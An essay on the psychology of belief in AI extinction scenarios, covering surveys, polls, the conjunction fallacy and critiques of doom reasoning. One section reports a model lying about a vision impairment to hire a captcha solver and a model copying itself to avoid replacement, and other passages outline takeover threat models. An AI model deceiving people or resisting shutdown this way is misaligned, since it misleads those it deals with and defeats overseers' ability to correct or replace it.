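# Why some people find AI extinction scenarios compelling

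## The extinction claim and what it means to explain a belief

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence think it could end the human species. In recent polls, a majority of Americans called this at least somewhat likely or at least a moderate risk. Other specialists find the idea absurd. Believers, who think extinction by AI is a serious possibility, and sceptics, who do not, argue about each other as well as about machines. Sceptics often explain the belief by the needs, fears or interests of the people who hold it. They say, for instance, that doom makes a gripping story or gives a life purpose. Believers explain the sceptics' calm in the same way.

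### The claim

The extinction claim has three parts. People may build machines that are better than humans at nearly every kind of thinking. Those machines may have goals that nobody intended. Because the machines are more capable than we are, we may be unable to stop them from pursuing those goals, even if this leads to our extinction. An extinction scenario is a step-by-step account of how this could happen.

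The worry is older than the electronic computer. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, trace it to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world, and to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that we should expect intelligent machines to take control. They also complain that Hollywood has distorted the worry by showing conscious machines that decide to destroy us, when scholars worry about machines that are powerful and indifferent.

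The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known academic statement, *Superintelligence* (2014). By a superintelligence he means any kind of mind that far outperforms human thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that humans consist of useful atoms and depend on many more resources nearby, so the outcome could easily be our rapid extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title states their thesis. Vold and Harris lay the argument out premise by premise, though critics dispute several of the premises. They conclude only that it is possible to build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence, which is a much weaker claim than either of the others. These differences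 matter for psychology because an explanation that fits a person who is sure of doom may not fit one who merely declines to rule it out.

People in the field often summarize their view as p(doom), their own probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The figures in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Yudkowsky above 95%. These figures are hard to compare because "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some wider class of disasters. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is listed at 10–25%. But in an interview that Yudkowsky and Soares quote in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, he gives this range for something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which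 many people might survive. In September 2026, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of a narrower event, AI killing all humans within the next decade, at above 10%, according to the Common Dreams article *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Sources can also give different figures for the same person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, at 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists him at 50%.

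### How many people hold it

The views of a few famous researchers are a poor guide to what the whole profession thinks. Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has polled researchers who publish in the leading AI conferences and journals. It asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question in 2023, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. AI Impacts collected its newest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Their median was 10% and their mean 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

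The doubling of the median probably doesn't reflect a large change of mind. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when rather few of them move, and the mean rose by only about two points. The spread is more informative. Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers, 51% of the researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about one person in ten replied, so people with strong feelings about the subject may be overrepresented. AI Impacts suspects that researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues it samples from.

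Answers vary a little with the wording of the question. In the 2023 round, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment above 10%, depending on the version they saw, according to a passage IFLScience quotes. When asked instead how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humans, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the example.

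AI researchers answer very differently when the question doesn't mention extinction. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them what worries them, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that the answers bore little resemblance to the headlines about doom. According to Portfolio, 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The answers to the two kinds of question are compatible, because a researcher can put 10% on a catastrophe and still think of deepfakes when someone asks what worries her. The newest AI Impacts answers show the same ordering, with 83% of respondents seeing the spread of false information as a substantial or extreme concern and 46% saying this of powerful AI with badly set goals. Whether the AI Impacts question overstates the worry, as Scientific American's headline *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic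 Risks* claims, depends on whether one wants to measure how likely researchers find the event or how much they think about it.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the organisers of an event at Harvard asked their audience a close variant of the AI Impacts question. Before the event began, the mean answer was 50.5% and the median fell in the 40–60% range. The paper attributes the difference from the AI Impacts result mainly to the kind of people who attend such events, but also to a change in the wording, fixed answer ranges and two years of progress in AI. Specialists also disagree widely. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, was before 2050. According to Omni, in *Forskare är splittrade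 kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at one Swedish university answered 60–80%, others called the evidence very weak, and a third group thought that too little is known for any estimate.

Some alarming figures from experts concern events far smaller than human extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) summarises an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The same article cites an earlier forecasting tournament that estimated the chance of human extinction from AI this century at near 3%.

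Public opinion polls offer verbal categories instead of percentages, so their results have no median, but wording affects these results too. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of respondents wanted a slowdown or called the pace of AI too fast. Two of the polls came about a week apart. CBS News and YouGov asked what companies should do about the speed of research, and 55% chose slowing down or stopping. Quinnipiac University offered the same two options but added the words "until their safety can be evaluated", and 77% chose one of them. The samples also differed, but the added condition very likely explains part of the gap because it sounds so reasonable.

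Three further results concern human extinction. They come from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Pollster | US adults | Dates | What respondents rated | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | 1,770 | October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely | SmarterArticles |
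| Politico/Public First | 2,064 | 13–15 September 2026 | The risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk | The Blaze |
| Quinnipiac University | 1,202 | 24–27 September 2026 | Concern about a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |

People can be concerned about a threat without thinking it likely, which may be why the Quinnipiac figure is the highest of the three. Public First also asked its question in five other countries. Irtafax, in *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), reports that 55% to 65% of respondents, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk. An average of 12% thought destruction was nearly certain, so the American 17% is on the high side.

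Both September polls followed a burst of bad news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, had said that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Yet the Yahoo News poll had found a majority eleven months earlier. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. The technology was the same for both groups, so something else must account for the difference, even if it is only the news that each group reads and trusts.

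The question of why people believe the extinction claim covers at least two sorts of people: a researcher who estimates a 10% chance of extinction, and a member of the public who ticks "somewhat likely" on a survey and may not have thought about it before. The explanation for one may not apply to the other.

### Explaining a belief and assessing it

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has said that concern about existential risk from AI "has all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". His remark describes the people who hold the belief, but listeners will tend to hear it as a claim about AI, and so confuse why people hold a belief with whether it is true. A psychological explanation accounts for a belief without appealing to the evidence for it, while a substantive argument addresses whether the risk is real, regardless of who makes it.

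Explaining why someone holds a belief doesn't necessarily show whether it is true. Ronald Fisher, a smoker and one of the founders of modern statistics, argued that the link between cigarettes and lung cancer did not prove causation, because some gene might give people both a taste for tobacco and the disease. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares present him as a brilliant man who deluded himself about a danger, though they leave open whether he knew better on some level. His smoking may well explain why the gene hypothesis appealed to him, but it isn't evidence for or against the gene. Finding out whether the gene exists requires studying smokers. Similarly, a man who gives up cigarettes because a fortune-teller frightened him is still right that they are dangerous. Philosophers call rejecting a belief merely because of its origin the genetic fallacy, although they disagree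 about when an origin does count against a belief.

Many psychological explanations rest on the idea of motivated reasoning. The social psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguished two kinds of motive. When people want an accurate answer, whatever it turns out to be, they tend to think longer and more carefully, but when they want a particular answer, they search their memories and the evidence for whatever supports it. Kunda thought they reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that seems reasonable, because they still want to see themselves as objective. She used "motivated reasoning" for both kinds of motive, but most writers now use it only for weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants.

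Suppose a couple has fallen in love with a house and the surveyor finds damp. They ask for a second opinion, recall a friend whose damp turned out to be harmless, and tell each other that surveyors always cover themselves. Each step is sensible, but if the surveyor had found nothing, they would have filed the report and called the bank. They feel prudent, but they are biased because they only double-check unwelcome news.

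Psychological explanations of the belief in AI extinction fall into four families:

- **The vivid story:** the future of AI is so open that a complete and dramatic account of it wins more belief than its evidence has earned.
- **The illusion of foresight:** nobody can foresee a future that depends on inventions still to come, and detailed reasoning about it only feels like knowledge.
- **Control and meaning:** a coming catastrophe gives frightened or aimless people an order to the world and a part to play in it.
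- **Projection or self-interest:** people read their own hunger for power into machines, or they gain money, status or influence from the alarm.

A vivid story or an illusion of foresight can mislead someone who wants only the truth. Explanations based on meaning or self-interest usually require a motive of Kunda's second kind, the wish to reach a particular conclusion. But hardly anyone wants humanity to die, so whoever offers these explanations has to show what people gain from the belief, since they would gain nothing from extinction itself.

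People explain disbelief and unconcern in much the same ways as belief. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people who build AI despite the danger have grown used to terrible odds, overrate their own chances of success and cling to a hopeful vision, and that some have never really felt what they say they believe. In a talk on why well-informed people disagree about the risk, the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen says he often hears both sides accused of self-interest, believers of wanting publicity or money for their non-profits and sceptics of wanting the wealth and power that would come with controlling the technology. He calls such explanations "too glib", pointing out that some believers have given up fortunes to work on safety and that the sceptics presumably want to stay alive.

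## The view that a vivid story gives an open future a definite shape

The future of AI is hard to think about because there is nothing definite to picture. Over fifty years AI might change work, schools, courts and armies, in an order nobody knows, and some of the effects might cancel others out. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can foresee such a future at all. An extinction scenario is much easier to picture because it is a story in which a machine pursues a goal, people lose control of it in stages a reader can follow, and everyone dies. So extinction may seem likely to some people because it is the only version of the future they can picture.

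This explanation doesn't require anyone to want to believe in AI extinction, even for the comfort of having a task and a deadline. But it treats two claims as one, though each needs separate evidence. The first is that people pay more attention to a vivid danger than to a dull one, and the second is that a detailed story seems more likely to come true than a vague one.

### Charismatic threats

Agar and Vilaça (2025) give the claim about attention its fullest treatment in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*. They accept that superintelligence is possible, perhaps even imminent, and that a hostile one would be very bad for us, but they ask how much we should worry about it.

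Agar and Vilaça start from the sociologist Max Weber, who used "charisma" for a quality that sets a person apart, so that others treat him as having superhuman or at least exceptional powers. They apply the word to dangers. A charismatic threat is one that draws more attention than the evidence for it justifies because it seems extraordinary. Conservationists already describe some animals as charismatic. The Siberian tiger, for example, attracts far more sympathy than the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered. Cancer has a similar status among diseases, and the physician Siddhartha Mukherjee called his best-selling book about it a biography. Agar and Vilaça's main example of a charismatic threat is Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. Superintelligence suits this role because its thinking is by definition beyond ours. A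 chess novice who loses to a grandmaster can study and perhaps become one, but nobody could hope to catch up with a superintelligence by studying.

Agar and Vilaça then point out how little it takes for a disaster to be possible. A group of friends could spend an hour listing horrible ways for humanity to die out, and most would deserve hardly any worry. An alien fleet hidden from our sensors could arrive in 2030 without breaking any known law of physics. In 1910 people feared the Earth's passage through the tail of Halley's Comet, but this fear had faded by the comet's next visit in 1986. Agar and Vilaça suggest that the fear of superintelligence may fade too, once people understand the physics better. This comparison doesn't help much, because the fear of the comet faded after the Earth had come through unharmed, and believers and sceptics disagree about whether we will survive superintelligence.

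Agar and Vilaça use the work of the economist Robert Shiller to explain how a threat acquires charisma. In *Narrative Economics* (2019), Shiller argued that simple stories spread like viruses and change what people do with their money. The story that cryptocurrency is the future of money, for instance, keeps people investing through one scandal after another. Agar and Vilaça think Hollywood spreads simple stories about extinction in the same way. They note that Skynet came up when Elon Musk discussed superintelligence with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in November 2023, and that most people who hear the name already know what it means.

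If the psychologist Elke Weber is right that we have a "finite pool of worry", people who worry more about one danger worry less about others. Agar and Vilaça fear that worrying about Skynet makes people worry less about climate change, which people in rich countries experience mostly as bad weather and bumpy flights.

They distinguish two ways in which our worry about a threat can change:

- **Intrinsic causes** are changes that come from new evidence about the threat. A scientific report that climate damage is speeding up would be an intrinsic cause of more worry, and a later refutation of the report would be an intrinsic cause of less.
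- **Extrinsic causes** are changes that come from anything else, such as a well-made film with likeable actors.

The television series *The Last of Us*, in which a mutated fungus nearly wipes out humanity, is an extrinsic cause of worry about fungi. A careful paper showing that such fungi had begun to infect mice would be an intrinsic one. Agar and Vilaça consider ChatGPT's achievements an intrinsic reason to worry "a bit more" about superintelligence, but they conjecture that part of the recent increase in worry has extrinsic causes.

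Agar and Vilaça propose a remedy they call imagination insurance. An insurer who sells holiday cover must first list everything that can go wrong, including lost luggage and upset stomachs, not just the kidnapping that customers remember from a film. Likewise, they want us to collect as many possible causes of extinction as we can before anyone decides how much each deserves. They want the list to come from many cultures, because they think Hollywood has narrowed what people can imagine. Agar recalls visiting Tonga in 2019, where people thought about their future in ways quite unfamiliar to him.

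The weak point of the argument is its conclusion that we tend to worry too much about superintelligence. To judge that, one would have to estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is and how soon it might arrive, but Agar and Vilaça write, "We offer no such analysis here." They give reasons to think that something besides evidence increases the worry, but the worry could have been too small to begin with. They accept that *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) may have brought public concern about climate change closer to the right level, even though climate scientists don't take the film's sudden ice age seriously. We can't tell whether *The Terminator* did the same for AI without the estimate they leave out.

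Their account also fits some believers better than others. Skynet may well be what a member of the public has in mind when a pollster asks about AI destroying humanity, but a researcher who works with these systems has other knowledge to draw on. Still, some of the film's imagery appears in academic work. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many treated AI as a human-like rival. Some tied the loss of control to machines becoming conscious, and one predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. As Bareis and colleagues acknowledge, the review covers only papers indexed in two academic databases, while much of this debate takes place in books and blogs.

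### Why detail persuades

Adding detail to a story can make it more convincing, but it can never make it more probable. The probability that events A and B both happen cannot exceed the probability that A happens, because A happens every time both do. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called breaking this rule the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman's most famous example concerns a fictional woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Even among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics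 courses, 36% made the mistake in a version with rating scales. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people judge how well a description fits Linda and don't consider how many possibilities it covers.

Some psychologists have objected that the students may have taken "probable" to mean something like "plausible", and the error becomes much rarer when participants give numbers of people instead of probabilities. This objection applies less to the experiments on forecasting, because people in those chose percentages from a scale. These experiments are also the closest to extinction scenarios. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability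 that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second estimate should have been no higher than the first, but it was more than three times as high. Two other pairs of questions showed the same pattern.

| Who answered | Outcome in 1983 | Estimate for the outcome alone | Added cause | Estimate with the cause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US–Soviet break in relations | 0.14% | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
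| Forecasters | 30% fall in US oil consumption | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| 245 students | Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

(The estimates are geometric means, a kind of average that very high answers distort less.)

Detail seems to persuade people when it explains the outcome. In another experiment, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29% when the age belonged to a second, unrelated man and so didn't help explain the heart attack. Extinction scenarios consist largely of explanatory links of this kind. The machine has a goal, so it needs resources, so it gets rid of whoever might take them away. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the ones before.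 A reader may find every step plausible and conclude that the whole scenario is likely, but its probability is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Adding a sixth plausible step improves the story even though it lowers the probability. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that scenarios often provide "illusory insight."

People who have read a scenario don't necessarily overestimate the danger. The experiment in Istanbul shows that the two groups' estimates can't both be right, but it doesn't show which was wrong. The analysts who considered only the diplomatic break may have guessed too low because they didn't think of an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that people who judge by scenarios tend to underrate outcomes that can come about in many ways, each unlikely, such as the failure of a careful plan. If a plan can fail in ten independent ways, each with a probability of 5%, it fails about 40% of the time.

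Sceptics tend to think that extinction by AI requires a long chain of events, every one of which must happen. Believers tend to think that our survival requires everything to go right, and that disaster could come by many routes, of which any written scenario describes one. If believers are correct, a detailed story may be very improbable even though extinction is not. AI Impacts asks researchers only about the outcome, so the wording of its survey question can't have produced a conjunction error, although a respondent may have a particular story in mind when she answers. Yudkowsky knows about the error and retells the Istanbul experiment in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, but people who know about it can still make it, as the graduate students showed.

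### How a test turns into a story

People can also add a plot when they retell real experiments. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compares two popular anecdotes with the records of the tests behind them.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told the first story on television and in a newspaper. In his version, OpenAI's model GPT-4 had to solve a captcha, one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. It couldn't, so it went to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle. Transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, show that researchers had instructed the model to hire a human, told it that it had a TaskRabbit account, and given it a false name and a credit card. The researchers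 also dealt with the worker on its behalf, and when it lost track they reminded it that the worker could solve captchas. Harari's version follows OpenAI's own published account of the test, which left out the prompts and the help.

The other anecdote comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who said in a London lecture in July 2025 that a chatbot had learned it was about to be replaced and had copied itself to another server. He concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine compares this account with transcripts from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. The researchers had ordered the model to promote renewable energy and told it that nothing else mattered. They then showed it a company email announcing that a different model would replace it because the company had dropped this aim. The email also explained how the model might copy itself.

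Both storytellers left out the human instructions, so the machine seemed to have its own motive. We would expect this if people remember and repeat whatever makes a good story, though two hand-picked anecdotes can't show how common it is. The full records are also less reassuring than the essay suggests. GPT-4 did come up with the vision impairment by itself. In the Apollo test, the instructions that the essay quotes gave the model a goal but didn't tell it to copy itself, which resembles what Hinton fears. He told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent will realise it has to survive to reach the goals we give it. (He also said that he had relied on a paragraph in a report on Claude 4, an Anthropic model, and it is unclear from the essay whether this was the same test.) Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, answered that people don't behave like this,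 since someone sent to fetch a coffee doesn't try to seize the world's resources on the way. But she added that AI systems with access to a bank account could do catastrophic damage "even if they're just role-playing".

The sceptical essay also got part of the story wrong. On 14 April 2026, the magazine announced that an earlier version had misdescribed how humans guided GPT-4.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

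Many critics say talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. All four groups then rated different effects of AI.

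The items about extinction modestly raised people's estimate of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Some of the change may have been reasonable, since a news item about a scientist's warning is weak evidence as well as a story, and Agar and Vilaça's two kinds of cause are hard to separate here. Ratings of present harms didn't reliably fall. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI's capacity to cause present harms 0.18 points higher than the control group did. Only the second experiment produced a result that favoured the critics. The extinction items lowered the expected impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment didn't reproduce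 this, and all its groups, including those who had just read about extinction, considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

However, rating scales let people give every danger a high score, and five news items may affect them less than a lifetime of films. Hoes stayed within the results when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The experiments also compare AI's dangers with one another, while Agar and Vilaça were worried about climate change.

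The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test of the finite pool of worry because it gave almost everyone a large new worry at the same time. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, when strict lockdown rules still applied. On three of four measures, people considered climate change just as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for themselves and their families, the average fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. But the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% from March to August 2020. On Facebook in the United States, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, found that people shared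 80% fewer links about climate change as the virus spread in spring 2020.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about climate change. An earlier poster by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reports that people whose worry about the virus grew also tended to worry more about climate change. Elke Weber herself co-wrote both.

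These results don't fully refute the idea. Earlier research found that concern about climate change fell during the recession of 2008, and Evensen and colleagues suggest that the issue has since become a permanent worry for many people, which newer issues may not be. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 article on stress and sleep in young people, cites studies in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts, and calls the evidence mixed. But the evidence for a limit on attention is much stronger than the evidence for a limit on worry. This suggests that Agar and Vilaça's argument could be repaired by basing it on attention, since a minister who spends an hour on a Skynet scenario can't spend that hour on flood defences, even if he worries about floods as much as ever. The sentence they quote from Elke Weber to support the finite pool is itself about attention, which she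 describes as "small and very finite".

### When the film makes the danger look unreal

Believers can reply that a famous film plot may also lead people to dismiss a real risk as fiction. Writers often use fictional terms for it. When Hoes announced her results online, she wrote that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the finding but objects strongly to that phrase. A commentator in The Wire Science calls the risk of AI destroying civilisation low, "be they Skynet or Lemony Snicket", likening the danger to something from a children's book.

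Agar and Vilaça's own definitions support this reply. If someone stops worrying about AI because it reminds her of *The Terminator*, she has received no new evidence, so the film is an extrinsic cause of worrying less. They say that pandemics have become "anti-charismatic" in this way, now that everyone is tired of lockdowns, but they don't consider that *The Terminator* might have the same effect on AI. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), artificial workers rebel and wipe out humanity, decades before anyone could have based such a story on the behaviour of a computer. That is a good reason not to treat the story as evidence, but it is no reason to think the event impossible. *Contagion*, a film about a global pandemic, came out in 2011, years before COVID-19.

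It is hard to say how often films have this effect. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, which is surprising if the story is as gripping as Agar and Vilaça believe. But the obstacles they name include reluctance to think about death, difficulty in grasping exponential growth and the lack of any link to people's own lives, all of which could exist without films. A writer's use of the word "Skynet" also doesn't show that the film made him a sceptic. The commentator in The Wire Science also argues that he sees no obvious path from the machine learning models of his day to an AI with hostile intentions, and he could have made that argument without seeing *The Terminator*.

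## The view that no one can foresee such a future

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, worries about people who have thought about AI for years. He believes that arguing at length about the far future makes people feel they know something nobody can know, and that they tend to conclude catastrophe is coming whatever the facts are. If he is right, studying extinction scenarios carefully doesn't protect people from error and may even cause it.

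### Cowen's argument

Cowen (2023), in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, argues that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives under two unusual conditions: their country dominated much of the world, which kept them fairly safe, and no new technology radically changed how people live. He calls this a bubble "outside of history". He thinks AI will end the second condition, and that the war in Ukraine and the tension over Taiwan may end the first. Hardly anyone is ready for this, he argues, so many people will panic or become disoriented.

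Cowen then says that nearly all the reactions to AI he sees are "copes", slang for beliefs that people adopt to make a hard situation easier to bear. He applies the word to optimists, pessimists and "extreme pessimists", among whom he counts Eliezer Yudkowsky. Since the label covers almost everyone, we can't use it to work out who is mistaken, and Cowen offers no evidence about what any of these people are coping with. The label may also apply to him, since he later recommends his own way of framing the question partly because it "helps me come to terms with current AI developments".

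Cowen thinks no one, including Yudkowsky and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is good at predicting the medium- or long-term effects of a radical technology. He allows that we can predict its short-term effects, though imperfectly. When the printing press was invented, nobody knew what it would lead to. It made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and Cowen suggests that it had a part in Europe's wars of religion. People also failed to foresee the effects of fire and fossil fuels.

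This is why it distresses Cowen to read about people who have argued themselves into believing that AI is a major threat to our existence. He says that as they go on arguing, they talk themselves into an "illusion of predictability". This mistake differs from the conjunction fallacy, because the people he criticizes may handle each probability correctly and still be wrong to think that the subject allows for useful probabilities at all.

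He also expects the illusion to favour pessimism, because describing how a changed world would work takes far more knowledge than describing its end. Someone asked in 1900 what the motor car would do to cities could have said at once that cars would run people over. To answer well, she would have had to think of suburbs, petrol taxes, traffic lights, supermarkets with large car parks and the decline of the tram, and of how each would affect the others. Cowen thinks the same happens in a conversation about AI. As it goes on, the case for destruction remains as simple as "boom!", while it gets harder to see how everything could fit together.

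Cowen says that one's "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" should take over. Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge a society relies on is scattered among millions of people, so no single mind can survey it. Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on discoveries that nobody can know in advance. Cowen concludes that we should be radically agnostic and treat every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. He considers extinction by AI a distant possibility, but he says the same of every other imaginable future and thinks its place among them "should not impress you very much".

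Cowen attributes the drift toward gloom to its being easier to destroy than to create, but this is a fact about the world as well as about conversation. A watch can break in many more ways than it can work, so a broken watch is easier both to describe and to bring about. Someone who becomes more pessimistic as she thinks about complicated systems may be noticing how fragile they are. To show that she has made a mistake, Cowen would need to show that destruction is even easier to describe than to cause, and he doesn't try. Many believers also expect a bad future because they think a much more capable agent usually gets what it wants, not because they can't picture a good future. That claim about power may be right or wrong whether or not anyone can picture the details.

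Cowen also cites no evidence that people's estimates rise as they talk. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, came close to testing this in a 2022 tournament. Specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) spent months discussing threats to humanity, with a financial incentive to persuade one another. Few of them changed their minds. They may have done all their arguing beforehand, but if Cowen were right, we would still expect their estimates of the danger to rise at least a little.

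### Confidence about distant things

Robin Hanson, an economist and Cowen's colleague at George Mason University, offers a psychological reason why people might overrate their knowledge of the far future. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he says that people give overconfident estimates about things that are abstract and far away. They trust simple theories with simple predictions and neglect messy details, whereas when they think about a particular case close at hand, they see everything that could go wrong. For example, people say yes when asked whether they will have a happy marriage, but they are much less sure that things will go well next week with the person they are seeing now, even though a happy marriage consists of such weeks.

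Hanson's evidence concerned when human-level AI would arrive. AI researchers often said that it was 40 or 50 years away. But in one survey, he recalls, the dates given for most people losing their jobs to machines were about twice as far off as the dates given for computers being able to do nearly everything. These answers are hard to reconcile, since employers would presumably use machines that did everything more cheaply. Hanson preferred to ask researchers how far their own specialty had come in the past 20 years, because someone who has struggled with a problem for that long knows what remains unsolved. Their answers suggested that human-level AI was at least a century away.

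Hanson did not apply the point to extinction. It can be extended, because an extinction scenario is about as abstract and remote as a topic can be, but it then supports only half of what Cowen says. The people in Hanson's example are confident that their marriages will be happy. Thinking from a distance would therefore explain why people feel sure about the future of AI, but not why they feel sure it will be terrible. It could just as well produce a confident optimist who has a simple theory of progress and neglects the messy details of controlling a superintelligence.

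Hanson takes the idea from construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. It holds that we picture things in simpler and more abstract terms when they are further away in time or space, less socially close to us, or less likely. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a friend's wedding in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*. A year ahead, a guest thinks about love and well-dressed people, but the day before, he thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

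Hundreds of published experiments had tested the theory's predictions, but few researchers had tried to repeat them. Calderon and colleagues did so with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. One of their four experiments repeated a 1998 study in which participants imagined doing ordinary things either tomorrow or next year, then chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. Locking a door, for example, could be described as putting a key in the lock or as securing the house. The theory predicted that people who imagined next year would choose the abstract description more often. They chose it slightly more often, an average of 9.41 times out of 19, compared with 9.09 for people who imagined tomorrow. That gap is 0.08 standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals differ from one another, compared with 0.92 in the original study.

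In the other three experiments, distance in space and low likelihood had no detectable effect. Social distance seemed to have the opposite of the predicted effect, until Calderon and colleagues accounted for the abstract descriptions also sounding nicer. They calculate that an experiment would need nearly 5,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they found for time, while the typical earlier study had 70.

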